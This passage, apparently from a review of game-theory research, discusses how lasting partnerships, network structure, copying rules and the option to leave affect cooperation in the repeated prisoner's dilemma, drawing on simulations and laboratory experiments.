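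According to Cohen and colleagues, all eight partners will now copy the defector. This also requires that none of them has a higher-scoring partner to copy instead. A player who met only cooperators averages 3 points, so defection spreads in this way only if the victims' other partners have been exploited too, or if the defector scores even higher. It is most likely to spread where defectors and unconditional cooperators are both fairly common.

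Exploitation of this kind happened in all the populations, whether or not partners changed, but what followed differed. Suppose everyone has four lasting partners whose own contacts do not overlap, and nearly everyone plays Tit for Tat. An error turns one player into a constant defector, and two of its partners are unconditional cooperators. The table shows average points per round if no more errors occur.

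| Period | The first defector | Its four partners | Their twelve other partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 (defects) | 2.25 or 2.44 (cooperate) | 3 (cooperate) |
| 2 | 1 (defects) | 1.75 (defect) | 2.44 (cooperate) |
| 3 | 2 (defects) | 2.44 (cooperate) | 3 (cooperate) |
| 4 | 3 (cooperates) | 3 (cooperate) | 3 (cooperate) |

The defector's 3.5 points are more than any cooperator can earn, so all four partners copy it. In the second period the original defector plays only defectors and scores 1 point. Each of its four copies plays the original defector and three Tit for Tat players, and scores 1.75. Those Tit for Tat players each have only one defector among their four partners and average 2.44, so the copies switch to Tit for Tat. The original defector switches one period later. By then the two unconditional cooperators have become Tit for Tat players, so the group is harder to exploit.

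If players got new partners in the second period, the five defectors would usually not play each other. Each would get 2 points a round from a Tit for Tat partner and 5 from an unconditional cooperator. A defector with two unconditional cooperators among its four partners would score 3.5 again and could gain four more imitators.

The shadow of the adaptive future is the effect of a strategy's current success on who will use it later. In a lasting network, the players who adopt a strategy are also the future partners of those already using it. This favors cooperation, because cooperators do well when their partners copy them, while defectors do badly when theirs do the same.

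Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in their records by picking out periods in which a population's average p was between 0.30 and 0.35 and its average q between 0.05 and 0.10. Such a population defects often but has begun to contain players who do not always retaliate. By the next period, average p fell by 0.016 where partners changed and rose by 0.052 in the fixed random network with unequal numbers of partners.

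In the same periods, they compared each player's p with the average p of its partners. The two were unrelated where partners changed, but in the fixed network, players who cooperated more also had more cooperative partners. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.34 in the fixed network. Few populations passed through this range, and the number of observations corresponds to 28 periods with changing partners and 21 with fixed ones. But the correlation is in the direction the explanation predicts. Copying among lasting partners produced assortment, although no player chose whom to meet.

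### The claim about distant links

Axelrod and colleagues returned to the comparison in 2002 with a practical concern in mind. Sociologists had worried since the nineteenth century that modern life would replace close communities with scattered contacts, and electronic communication had revived that worry. People who deal with each other in a small town tend to share acquaintances, while those in a large company that relies on electronic messages may share very few.

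They concluded that networks do not need clustering to establish and sustain cooperation, "provided that the linkages are stable". Stable links are essential, because random networks without them did about as badly in the 2002 simulations as in those of 2001.

| Who plays whom | Mean payoff, 2001 | Mean payoff, 2002 | Runs above 2.3 points, 2002 | Average periods to reach 2.3, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
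| New random partners every period | 1.091 | 1.098 | 1 of 30 | 1,923 |
| Fixed neighbours on a lattice | 2.557 | 2.557 | 30 of 30 | 24 |
| Fixed random partners, four each | 2.575 | 2.575 | 30 of 30 | 26 |

The lattice and fixed-network figures match the 2001 figures to three decimal places, and so do the shares of time these populations stayed above 2.3 points. The 2002 paper therefore does not look like an independent replication of those two results.

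The first row contains something new. In 2001, players with changing partners played varying numbers of games, mostly against different opponents. In 2002, they had exactly four partners in each period and played each of them twice, like the players with fixed random partners. The two conditions therefore differed only in whether partners stayed the same from one period to the next, so the comparison between 1.098 and 2.575 is the cleanest evidence for context preservation in either paper.

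The 2002 version also casts further doubt on the idea that chance pairs of Tit for Tat players start the bursts of cooperation. Only one of its 30 populations with changing partners reached 2.3 points, compared with nine in 2001. Bursts should have been more common in the 2002 version if pairs started them, because two Tit for Tat players who meet there do outscore the defectors around them. Something other than isolated pairs must have started many of the earlier bursts, perhaps the uneven number of games, which could give a few cooperators a lucky set of partners.

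### How stable do links have to be?

Players in the simulations either kept the same partners for the whole run or met strangers in each period. Real contacts come and go in more complicated patterns. Later researchers simulated one-round games on recorded contacts, with players who either always cooperated or always defected. Their results do not show that more persistence is always better.

Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, used two records of who was near whom. One covered about 100 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over several months, and the other covered 78 participants at a four-day conference. Simulated players met whoever had been near them in each short interval, added up their scores over a number of intervals, and then compared their totals with that of a randomly chosen contact. Frequent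 comparisons favoured defectors. With the university data, cooperation increased as the time between comparisons grew to about two months, after which the results were almost the same as on a fixed network.

Consistent with Cohen and colleagues, Cardillo and colleagues found that cooperation suffered when players changed strategies as fast as their contacts changed. But when they rearranged the data to make individual links less persistent, cooperation usually rose, so lasting links in the real sequences had reduced it somewhat.

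Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks*, found that cooperation was highest when networks changed at an intermediate rate. They divided contacts among conference participants, pupils at a French high school and office workers into a series of networks, each covering a few hours. Players copied one another for a set number of generations on one network before moving to the next. They usually cooperated more than on a single fixed network containing all the contacts, and cooperated less only when the network changed after very few generations, before cooperators had time to establish themselves. Too little change also reduced cooperation, and Li and colleagues suggest that dense, slowly changing networks let defectors go on exploiting cooperators.

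Li and colleagues' comparison isolates persistence less well than the 2002 one. A network covering a few hours has fewer links than one covering several days, so players also had fewer partners at a time, and small neighbourhoods can themselves favour cooperation. These later models also lack retaliation. A Tit for Tat player loses to a constant defector only in the first round of each game, but an unconditional cooperator loses every time they meet, so a lasting link to a defector does much more harm in the later models. This may be why breaking links helped cooperation in them but destroyed it in the simulations of Cohen and colleagues.

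*Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) simulated players whose partners stayed the same while the people they copied changed. This lowered the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs to spread, so persistence may matter more in whom players play with than in whom they copy, at least in that model.

### What the simulations can establish

Cohen and colleagues called their result only an "existence proof", which Axelrod explained in 2000 as a simulation showing that a certain outcome can follow from a given set of assumptions. Unlike a theorem, which covers every value of w and the payoffs that meets its conditions, a simulation covers only the combinations tried, and others may give different results. Cohen and colleagues found similar overall results in populations of up to 4,096 players. They suggested that the spread of distant contacts need not destroy cooperation,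 but did not predict that cooperation would survive in any particular network.

Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod also found that cooperation does not always require lasting partners. Their 1999 working paper, *The Emergence of Social Organization in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a wider set of experiments that varied the available strategies, how players changed them, and who met whom. High levels of cooperation sometimes arose even when players met at random, if they used simple deterministic strategies and an evolutionary procedure selected among them. The arrangements of neighbours that supported cooperation differed in shape but had context preservation in common. Axelrod adds that players can also sustain cooperation if they merely tend to interact with others who share an arbitrary characteristic.

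The model fits some of the original examples better than others. It represents rapid changes of strategy directly, but none of the 256 players ever leaves. One can treat a change of strategy as the arrival of a new person in the same position, but only if newcomers inherit their predecessors' contacts and learn from those contacts. This is plausible for someone who takes over a post in a university department, but less so for a new legislator who builds alliances from scratch. The effect also depends on players copying only those they have played with.

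Finally, as in the laboratory experiments, the players can neither choose nor leave their partners. Riccardo Boero, Giangiacomo Bravo and Flaminio Squazzoni later criticised the argument for persistence on these grounds.

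## When fixed partners help: who copies whom, and experiments on networks

Fixed partners sustained cooperation in the simulations of Cohen and colleagues, but the simulated players copied their partners, looked only for the highest score, and could not count the rounds of a game. Other models change these assumptions, and several experiments have put people on fixed networks to see whether they behave like the simulated players.

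### Copying the people you play with

In the simulations, when players copied their lasting partners, cooperators ended up with cooperative partners. The same kind of assortment occurs in nature when offspring settle close to their parents, which biologists call limited dispersal. A plant whose seeds fall nearby grows among relatives, so any benefit it provides to its neighbours goes mostly to plants that share its genes.

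Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how large that benefit has to be. In their model, players on a fixed network either always cooperate or always defect. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. From time to time a random player gives up its strategy and takes over a neighbour's, and it is more likely to choose a neighbour who scores well. This process favours cooperation if

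b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. "Favours" means that a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors has a better chance of eventually converting everyone than the 1/N that a harmless variant has.

With four neighbours, the benefit b must be more than four times the cost c. Suppose a player about to change its strategy has a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours. Each of these two has three other neighbours. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its three than the defector has. It therefore receives b more than the defector but loses 4c by helping its four neighbours. Its payoff is higher than the defector's by c when b = 5c, and lower by c when b = 3c.

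The biologist William Hamilton proposed a similar rule in 1964 for help between relatives. It requires b/c to exceed 1/r, where r is the degree of relatedness. Four neighbours correspond to a relatedness of one quarter, as between half-siblings. Cooperation is easier with fewer neighbours because each player's payoff depends more on each neighbour.

The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k and that the game has only a small influence on whom players copy. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500, and the results agreed well with the derivation, especially in the larger populations. When people have different numbers of neighbours, using the average for k works fairly well. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the theory to links of unequal strength by replacing k with an effective number of neighbours.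 *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* adds that cooperation can succeed at a lower ratio if well-connected players change their strategies less often than others.

In these models, players copy the same people they play with. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, separated the two by giving each player h partners to play with and g people to copy, of whom l are in both groups. The condition for cooperation then becomes

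b/c > hg/l.

The table applies this to players with four partners.

| People a player can copy | How many of them are also partners | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | no ratio is enough |

Two people become alike when one copies the other, not merely by playing together. If players copy people they never play with, cooperators meet other cooperators no more often than defectors do, even if everyone keeps the same partners forever.

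The formula also suggests why reshuffling did so much damage in the simulations of Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod. Their players always copied someone they had just played with, but everyone then got new partners, so players rarely met those they had copied again. The effect on cooperation depends on whether the links used for copying and playing continue to coincide, and changing whom a player copies is not always harmful. As the previous section described, *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* found that it lowered the required ratio when partners stayed the same.

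People might not copy their partners, since a neighbour may do well because of its other partners, and the same strategy may do badly with a different set. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* makes this point about players who face different sets of partners, and instead models players who reconsider their own strategies. In a random network, two partners rarely share other partners, so the objection applies more there than in a close-knit group.

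### Other copying rules and other games

Small changes in how players copy can raise the required ratio or make cooperation impossible. In the version above, a player updating its strategy must copy a neighbour. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that if the player can also keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its own score, b/c must exceed k + 2, which for four neighbours is 6 instead of 4. This version is closer to the simulations of Cohen and colleagues, whose players copied a partner only if that partner had scored higher.

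In a third version, a high-scoring player imposes its strategy on a random neighbour, and cooperation never has an advantage. A cooperator then competes with an adjacent defector. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, and only the cooperator gives up points to help others. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak note that biologists had found the same cancellation in 1992. Limited dispersal surrounds altruists with relatives, but it can also make them compete with those relatives.

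Martin Nowak and Robert May had used a simpler rule in 1992. Their players stood on a square lattice, had no memory, and copied whichever neighbour scored highest. Perc and colleagues explain that cooperation could still last because players inside a compact cluster of cooperators meet no defectors.

Such a cluster can grow along a straight border with defectors when each player has four neighbours and the standard payoffs apply. A cooperator at the border has three cooperative neighbours and scores 9 points. The defector across from it exploits one cooperator and scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 8 points, so it copies the cooperator and the cluster expands. But cooperation can also retreat inside the cluster, where a lone defector scores 20 points and its neighbours copy it because no cooperator can score more than 12.

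Networks can also reduce cooperation in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a drift. Suppose each gains 4 points for getting home, and clearing the snow subtracts 2 points, split between them if both shovel. Two shovellers get 3 points each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, both get nothing. A driver does better by shovelling when the other won't, so some cooperation survives even when players meet at random. With these numbers, shovelling and not shovelling score equally when two thirds of players shovel.

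Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli concluded in 2004 that spatial arrangement often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. Each player in that game does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, but copying makes neighbours alike. Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, however, found that networks increased cooperation in the snowdrift game under both of the copying rules that can favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Their formulas assume that scores have little influence on copying, so the two results need not conflict. Together, the results show that one can infer little about cooperation from a network without knowing how people learn.

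### What retaliation adds

The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not reduce to one benefit and one cost, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, give a general form of the rule for such cases. In the notation used here, the number of neighbours must be less than

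(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

With the standard payoffs this is 7/3, so four neighbours are too many under the rule. But the rule describes players who cannot retaliate. In the simulations of Cohen and colleagues, players could retaliate, and cooperation flourished with four fixed partners.

Over four rounds, two Tit for Tat players get 12 points each, while a constant defector gets 8 against a Tit for Tat player. Choosing between these two strategies for the whole game is therefore no longer a prisoner's dilemma, since the best reply to Tit for Tat is Tit for Tat. Putting the four-round totals into the formula (T = 8, R = 12, P = 4 and S = 3) makes the denominator negative, so Tit for Tat has the advantage over constant defection with any number of neighbours.

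A fixed network can still help Tit for Tat players, because they score less than defectors if they meet partners at random and make up less than a fifth of the population. Copying among lasting partners can bring them together long before they are that common. But protecting cooperators who never retaliate is much harder, so the simulations of Cohen and colleagues and the models without retaliation test different effects of a fixed network.

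### Players who cannot count to four

No strategy in the simulations refers to the round number, so copying and error cannot produce a player who plays Tit for Tat for three rounds and defects in the fourth.

Such a player would get 14 points (3 + 3 + 3 + 5) against a Tit for Tat partner, who would get 9. Once this strategy was common, cooperation could unravel backwards from the last round, as it did in Nachbar's simulations. The next table shows what would happen on a fixed network in which each player has four partners, whose other contacts do not overlap, and copies the best-scoring partner. In each row, the established players start to defect one round later than the newcomer. All scores are average points per game.

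| The newcomer defects in | Established players among themselves | A newcomer with four established partners | An imitator with one partner of its own kind and three established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last round | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| The last two rounds | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| The last three rounds | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| All four rounds | 6 | 8 | 7 |

In every row, both the newcomer and its imitators outscore the established players, so the new strategy keeps spreading. Fixed partners can stop an abrupt change from Tit for Tat to full defection, but they would not stop this gradual one.

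Once everyone defected, two neighbouring Tit for Tat players could start cooperation again. The likely result is a cycle of cooperation and defection instead of the lasting cooperation in the published simulations.

Leaving out strategies that count rounds is reasonable if people do not know when a game will end, because counting would not help them. Traders who make a few deals with one another may not know which deal will be their last. For legislators who know the date of the next election, however, the simulations leave out one of the main reasons to defect.

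### People on fixed networks

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues tested whether people copy successful neighbours. They divided 400 German biology students into 25 groups of 16. In each of 25 rounds, each student chose one move to play against all four neighbours on a small lattice. Defecting on a cooperator earned 40 cents, mutual cooperation 30, mutual defection 10 and cooperating with a defector nothing. Students in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten got new positions after every round. The students knew which kind of group they were in and saw their neighbours' moves and earnings.

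In both conditions, about 70 percent of students cooperated at the start and cooperation then declined. Keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference. The conditions themselves differed less than in the simulations, because in a group of 16, two neighbours still had a 4 in 15 chance of being neighbours again after a reshuffle. But stable clusters of cooperators did not appear even where neighbours were fixed. Only 45 of the 5,760 decisions in those groups came from a cooperator with four cooperative neighbours, while 1,400 came from a defector surrounded by defectors.

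In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts examined clustering instead of persistence. 24 people recruited online each had five fixed neighbours for ten rounds. In each round, they decided how much of an allowance to contribute to a pool that grew before they and their neighbours shared it. The networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, to a random network in which hardly any were.

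Average contributions fell in much the same way on all five networks. This agrees only in a limited sense with the claim by Axelrod and colleagues that cooperation does not need clustering, because lasting links did not keep contributions up either.

The largest of these experiments took place in schools across Aragón, Spain. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) put 625 people on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Players earned 10 points for defecting against a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation and nothing when facing a defector. Many simulations had predicted that the uneven network would be especially good for cooperation.

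Cooperation did not differ between the two networks. On both, it began at around 60 percent, dropped quickly to about 40 and settled near 30 over 51 rounds. The same people then played 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation was low from the start. This may partly reflect what they had learned on the fixed networks. The comparison between the two fixed networks does not have this problem.

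### What people did instead of copying

In the German experiment, 62 percent of the first decisions matched the rule of copying the best-scoring neighbour, but with only two moves available, random choices would match it half the time. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a model in which people either copy or choose at random, and estimated that copying explained only about a quarter of the first decisions. The share rose to about 70 percent by the end, when most people were defecting.

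Students also changed their moves when they had nobody different to copy. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28 percent of the time, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated this much random switching, fixed and changing neighbours produced almost the same amount of cooperation. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the students' decisions and found that students adjusted their moves in the same way whether or not their neighbours changed.

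Frequent random changes cannot be the whole explanation, because cooperation survived in the simulations of Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, where errors also kept introducing new strategies. But the simulated players kept each strategy for a whole four-round game with each partner, so they could retaliate before strategies changed, whereas the students could switch after every round.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that, on the Spanish networks, the difference in earnings between nearby cooperators and defectors did not predict anyone's next move, even though players could see it on screen. People who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had just defected responded little to their neighbours, and if anything became less likely to cooperate when more neighbours cooperated. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional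 cooperation. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) had already reported it on a smaller lattice.

At the border of a cluster, with the Spanish payoffs, a cooperator with three cooperative neighbours earns 21 points, and the defector next to it earns 10. A player who copied high scorers would switch to cooperation. A moody conditional cooperator who has just defected sees one cooperator among four neighbours and will probably defect again. Meanwhile, the cooperator has a defecting neighbour and is a little more likely to give up. Defectors don't join the cluster despite its higher scores, and it shrinks from the outside. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) reports that clusters broke up in this way within a few rounds, when the cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating defectors.

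Suri and Watts secretly added computer players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People gave more if they had a neighbour that contributed everything and less if they had one that contributed nothing. When neighbours also knew each other, their contributions became more alike, but this could lower them as easily as raise them. Generosity did not spread beyond immediate neighbours, and people with two computer neighbours that contributed everything gave less than people with one, apparently because some saw a chance to free-ride.

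The small effect of the network's shape is less surprising if people ignore others' earnings when they change their behaviour. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* reports that learning models in which people ignore others' payoffs make the same predictions for a wide range of networks.

### When the benefit was large enough

David Rand and colleagues offered a different reason for the negative results. According to the theory, networks help only if the benefit is large compared with the number of neighbours, and most experiments did not meet this condition. The table gives the limit that Rand and colleagues calculated for each experiment.

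| Experiment | Neighbours per person | Must be fewer than | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.67 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes |

They then ran their own experiments. In the first, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds in small groups arranged in a ring, with one neighbour on each side. Cooperating cost 10 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour six times as much, well above the required ratio of 2. When students kept their positions, cooperation stayed high. When they changed places every round, it declined, and in the second half of the game it was significantly lower than in the fixed rings.

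A ring shows why the ratio could matter. A cooperator between two cooperators pays 20 units and receives 120, for a gain of 100. A cooperator at the end of a cluster gains only 40, and the defector next to it gains 60. If the cooperator at the end copies its best-scoring neighbour, it will copy the cooperator who gained 100 and keep cooperating. If each neighbour received only twice the cost, the cooperator inside the cluster and the defector outside it would both gain 20, so copying the best scorer would no longer reliably keep the cooperator at the end cooperating.

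In the second experiment, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds without being told the number in advance. Rand and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the ratio of benefit to cost, setting each at 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off in the three versions where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and continued to fall in the others. A ratio equal to the number of neighbours was no better than a lower one. Even in the three versions with a higher ratio, cooperation declined if players changed places every round.

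Where the condition was met, cooperators soon had a larger share of cooperative neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more. This assortment did not appear in the other versions. The result also held after Rand and colleagues allowed for the possibility that a larger benefit alone makes people cooperate more.

The shadow of the future alone does not explain this pattern. If all neighbours responded to a defection with Grim Trigger, cooperation would be an equilibrium whenever w is at least c/b, regardless of the number of neighbours. This threshold is one half when b/c is 2 and one sixth when b/c is 6. People in the fixed networks were likely enough to meet again in all nine versions, but cooperation was stable in only three.

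This is the best experimental evidence that lasting links can help people cooperate, but it does not establish that they help for the reason the theory gives. The rule comes from a model in which players copy successful neighbours, and people on the Spanish networks did not do this. The rule also describes which strategy will eventually take over a large population when scores have little influence, whereas these games lasted 15 or 50 rounds among about 8 or 24 people. Traulsen and colleagues found that earnings influenced their students too strongly for such formulas always to apply. High benefits and few neighbours might also help conditional cooperators, because they have less to lose from one defector and fewer neighbours who might defect.

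The Spanish results are an exception, because both networks met the condition and cooperation still fell to about 30 percent. Rand and colleagues object that each network was run only once, so chance could have affected the results. The lattice also fails the stricter version of the rule, in which players may keep their own strategies. With four neighbours, that version requires a ratio above 6, and the payoffs were equivalent to 5.67. The uneven network meets even the stricter version on average. Meeting the condition seems to make lasting cooperation more likely but does not ensure it.

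None of these experiments closely reproduced the simulations of Cohen and colleagues. In the simulations, a Tit for Tat player with one defecting partner could punish that partner and keep cooperating with the other three, but people in the experiments had to make the same choice towards all their neighbours. A German student with one defecting neighbour could retaliate only by also taking 30 cents from each of three cooperators, who then had a reason to stop cooperating.

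## The option to leave a partner

Leaving is a more precise punishment than defecting on every neighbour, because it ends only one partnership. But defectors can also leave, and their victims cannot then retaliate.

In most models of leaving, either player can end the partnership after any round. Both then join a pool of unattached players, and each gets a new partner from the pool at random. Players can't choose among partners they already know, and they don't learn how a stranger has behaved before.

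### Defecting and moving on

If everyone cooperates in the first round with each new partner, a player who always defects and moves on earns 5 points in every round, while the others earn 3 at most. A higher w does not deter this player, who does not want another round with the same partner. Greater patience does not deter defection either. If players value each round at 90 percent of the one before, defecting and leaving is worth 50 points, while steady cooperation is worth 30.

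If players can leave their partners, no equilibrium can have everyone cooperating from the first round of every partnership. Graser and colleagues call this the most important result in earlier work on leaving. It applies to any strategy that opens with cooperation, however harshly it would punish a defector in the second round, because the defector has already left. At w = 0.9, Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger are both equilibria if players have to stay together, but neither is if they can leave.

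The argument assumes that players who leave find a new partner immediately. If they had to spend a round alone first, scoring 1 point, a player who kept defecting and leaving would alternate between 5 points and 1. That averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, although a player who prefers earlier points would still defect. With two rounds alone, the average falls to 2.33, and a patient player would cooperate. In a review of this work, Axelrod cites a 1998 simulation by Macy and Skvoretz in which the level of cooperation depended partly on the size of the penalty for leaving.

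### The trust-building phase

Players can impose a similar delay on each other by starting every partnership with mutual defection. In the arrangement Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara analysed in 2009, each player defects for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperates for as long as the partner does, and leaves if the partner departs from this pattern, even by cooperating too early. Players learn little about each other in the opening rounds, known as the trust-building phase, since someone who plans to cheat later will defect in them too. The phase discourages cheating because a player who loses a partner must go through it again with the next one.

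Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, calculated how long the opening has to be. In their model, two players follow fixed sequences of moves and go back to the beginning whenever their moves differ. They restart with the same partner, but if everyone uses the same sequence, restarting is worth exactly as much as starting with a stranger.

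With the standard payoffs, one opening round of mutual defection is never enough to deter cheating. Players who keep to the sequence earn 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on. A player who cheats in the second round of every partnership earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on. Both average 3 points in the long run, but the cheater gains 2 extra points in one round and loses them in the next, so cheating is better for anyone who prefers earlier points even slightly. With two opening rounds, the cheater earns 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, which averages only 2.33.

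To find how patient players must be, let d be the discount factor, meaning the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now, whoever the partner is. Cheating in a cooperative round gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3). The cheater then has to go through n opening rounds with a new partner and loses 2 points in each (1 instead of 3). After that, the cheater is back in a cooperative partnership and faces the same choice as before. Cooperation is stable if the losses are worth at least as much as the gain:

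2(d + d² + … + dⁿ) ≥ 2.

If n is 1, this requires d to be at least 1, which is impossible for a player who discounts the future at all. If n is 2, it requires d + d² ≥ 1, so d must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The table gives the values at d = 0.9 of keeping to the sequence and of cheating whenever cooperation begins.

| Opening rounds of mutual defection | Keeping to the sequence | Cheating every partner | Lowest d that makes cooperation stable |
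|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | none |
| 1 | 28 | 28.9 | none |
| 2 | 26.2 | 22.0 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 18.5 | 0.544 |

As the opening gets longer, the required d approaches 0.5, which is the Grim Trigger threshold. An endless opening would be the same punishment as permanent defection. But the extra rounds lower the payoffs of everyone who keeps to the sequence, including players who would never have cheated.

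No other deviation from the pattern benefits a player. A player who cooperates during the opening gets nothing in that round and loses the partner, and a player who leaves during the opening just has to start it again.

The number of opening defections needed depends on the payoffs. In general, n opening defections are enough when (R − P)(d + d² + … + dⁿ) ≥ T − R. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, one is enough for any d of at least 0.5. If it is 6, two are enough only if d is at least 0.82. Graser and colleagues prove, for a simpler set of payoffs, that when a given number of opening defections is too few, every equilibrium begins with more.

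New pairs also have an incentive to skip the opening. At d = 0.9, each partner would get 30 points if they cooperated at once, but only 26.2 if they defected twice first. One pair could safely skip the opening as long as everybody else kept the custom, because a cheater would still face two rounds of mutual defection with the next partner. If every pair skipped it, however, nothing would deter cheating.

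### Patience and break-ups

When players cannot leave a partner, w can combine a player's patience with the chance that the pair will meet again. The option to leave requires separate parameters for the two, because a player whose partnership ends keeps earning points with someone else.

Russell and colleagues also considered partnerships that can end by chance, after which the players begin a new opening. Let s be the chance that a partnership survives to the next round if neither player wants to end it. The condition for stability is the same, with d × s in place of d. With two opening rounds, d × s must be at least 0.618, so if d is 0.9, s must be at least 0.69. People who are likely to lose a partner anyway have less reason to protect the partnership. If the chance of a break-up in each round is one half or more, no opening is long enough for stability, however patient the players are.

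Patience and survival have the same effect on the temptation to cheat, but they affect scores differently. Impatience makes players care less about later points without taking any away, while break-ups send honest players back to the opening. If the opening lasts n rounds and each partnership has a chance s of surviving each round, a share sⁿ of all rounds falls after the opening, so the average score per round is 1 + 2sⁿ. With two opening rounds, the average is 2.96 points if 99 percent of partnerships survive each round, 2.62 if 90 percent do, and 1.77 if 62 percent do.

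A population must also arrive at a suitable sequence of opening moves. Russell and colleagues modelled a large population in which sequences that score above average become more common. Players could choose any sequence of three moves, with the last move repeated forever. The outcome depended on the initial numbers of constant defectors and of players who defected twice and then cooperated. At d = 0.9, the population ended up defecting twice and then cooperating unless constant defectors started out more than 1.42 times as numerous as the other group.

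Longer sequences add many more possibilities. With seven moves and very patient players, 17 sequences are stable. One is constant defection. The other 16 begin with at least two defections and end in steady cooperation, though some include further defections in between. In simulations from random starting points, populations tended to settle on sequences with long openings rather than the shortest one that would have worked. Players who are still defecting can easily exploit one who starts cooperating early. As the sequences got longer, a smaller and smaller share of the starting populations settled on the best one.

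### Why defectors end up with each other

So far, we have assumed that a cheater always finds a cooperative stranger. That is realistic when cheaters are rare, but not when they are common, because cooperators who find one another stay together and leave the pool of available partners.

Suppose half of a large population cooperates with every new partner and leaves if the partner defects, while the other half always defects and leaves after every round. Everyone starts unattached, and partnerships end only when someone leaves. In the first round, half of the cooperators meet another cooperator and stay together. The other half return to the pool with all the defectors, so cooperators make up only a third of the pool in the second round. The table shows how this continues and the average points each group earns per round.

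| Round | Cooperators' share of the pool | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 2.57 | 1.57 |

The cooperators earn more per round from the third round on, and their total passes the defectors' total in the sixth. Cooperators meet their share of defectors at first but don't stay with them. This produces assortment even though nobody can recognise a cooperator in advance.

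This effect does not apply to a lone defector, who can go on earning 5 points a round as long as chance break-ups keep supplying the pool with cooperators. The option to leave therefore protects cooperators better against many defectors than against a few. The proof that cooperation cannot start in the first round is compatible with simulations in which players who cooperate from the first round do very well, because the proof is about a single defector among cooperators and the simulations start with many defectors.

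### Cooperate, and leave after a defection

Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, simulated a large, anonymous market society in which players could leave their partners after every game. Their strategies had no memory, and nobody could identify or trace a defector. Self-interested players could still come to cooperate without the conditions that researchers usually thought cooperation needed.

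A simple rule that always cooperates and leaves any partner who defects has done well in several later studies. In *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, Vanberg and Congleton (1992) called it a "moral program" because it never defects, even in retaliation, and found that it succeeded against a variety of rivals, including Tit for Tat. They used this result to argue that being moral can be rational. In their view, one should judge morality as a general disposition, by comparing how well people with different dispositions do, rather than by whether each act benefits the person who does it.

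The EdK-Group (2000), in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, extended Schuessler's work to a wider set of strategies. Some were designed to stay with defectors and try to reform them, and others to profit from changes in the pool over time. According to Axelrod, the opportunistic strategies often did fairly well, but in most settings the most successful of the 15 was again to cooperate and leave at the first defection.

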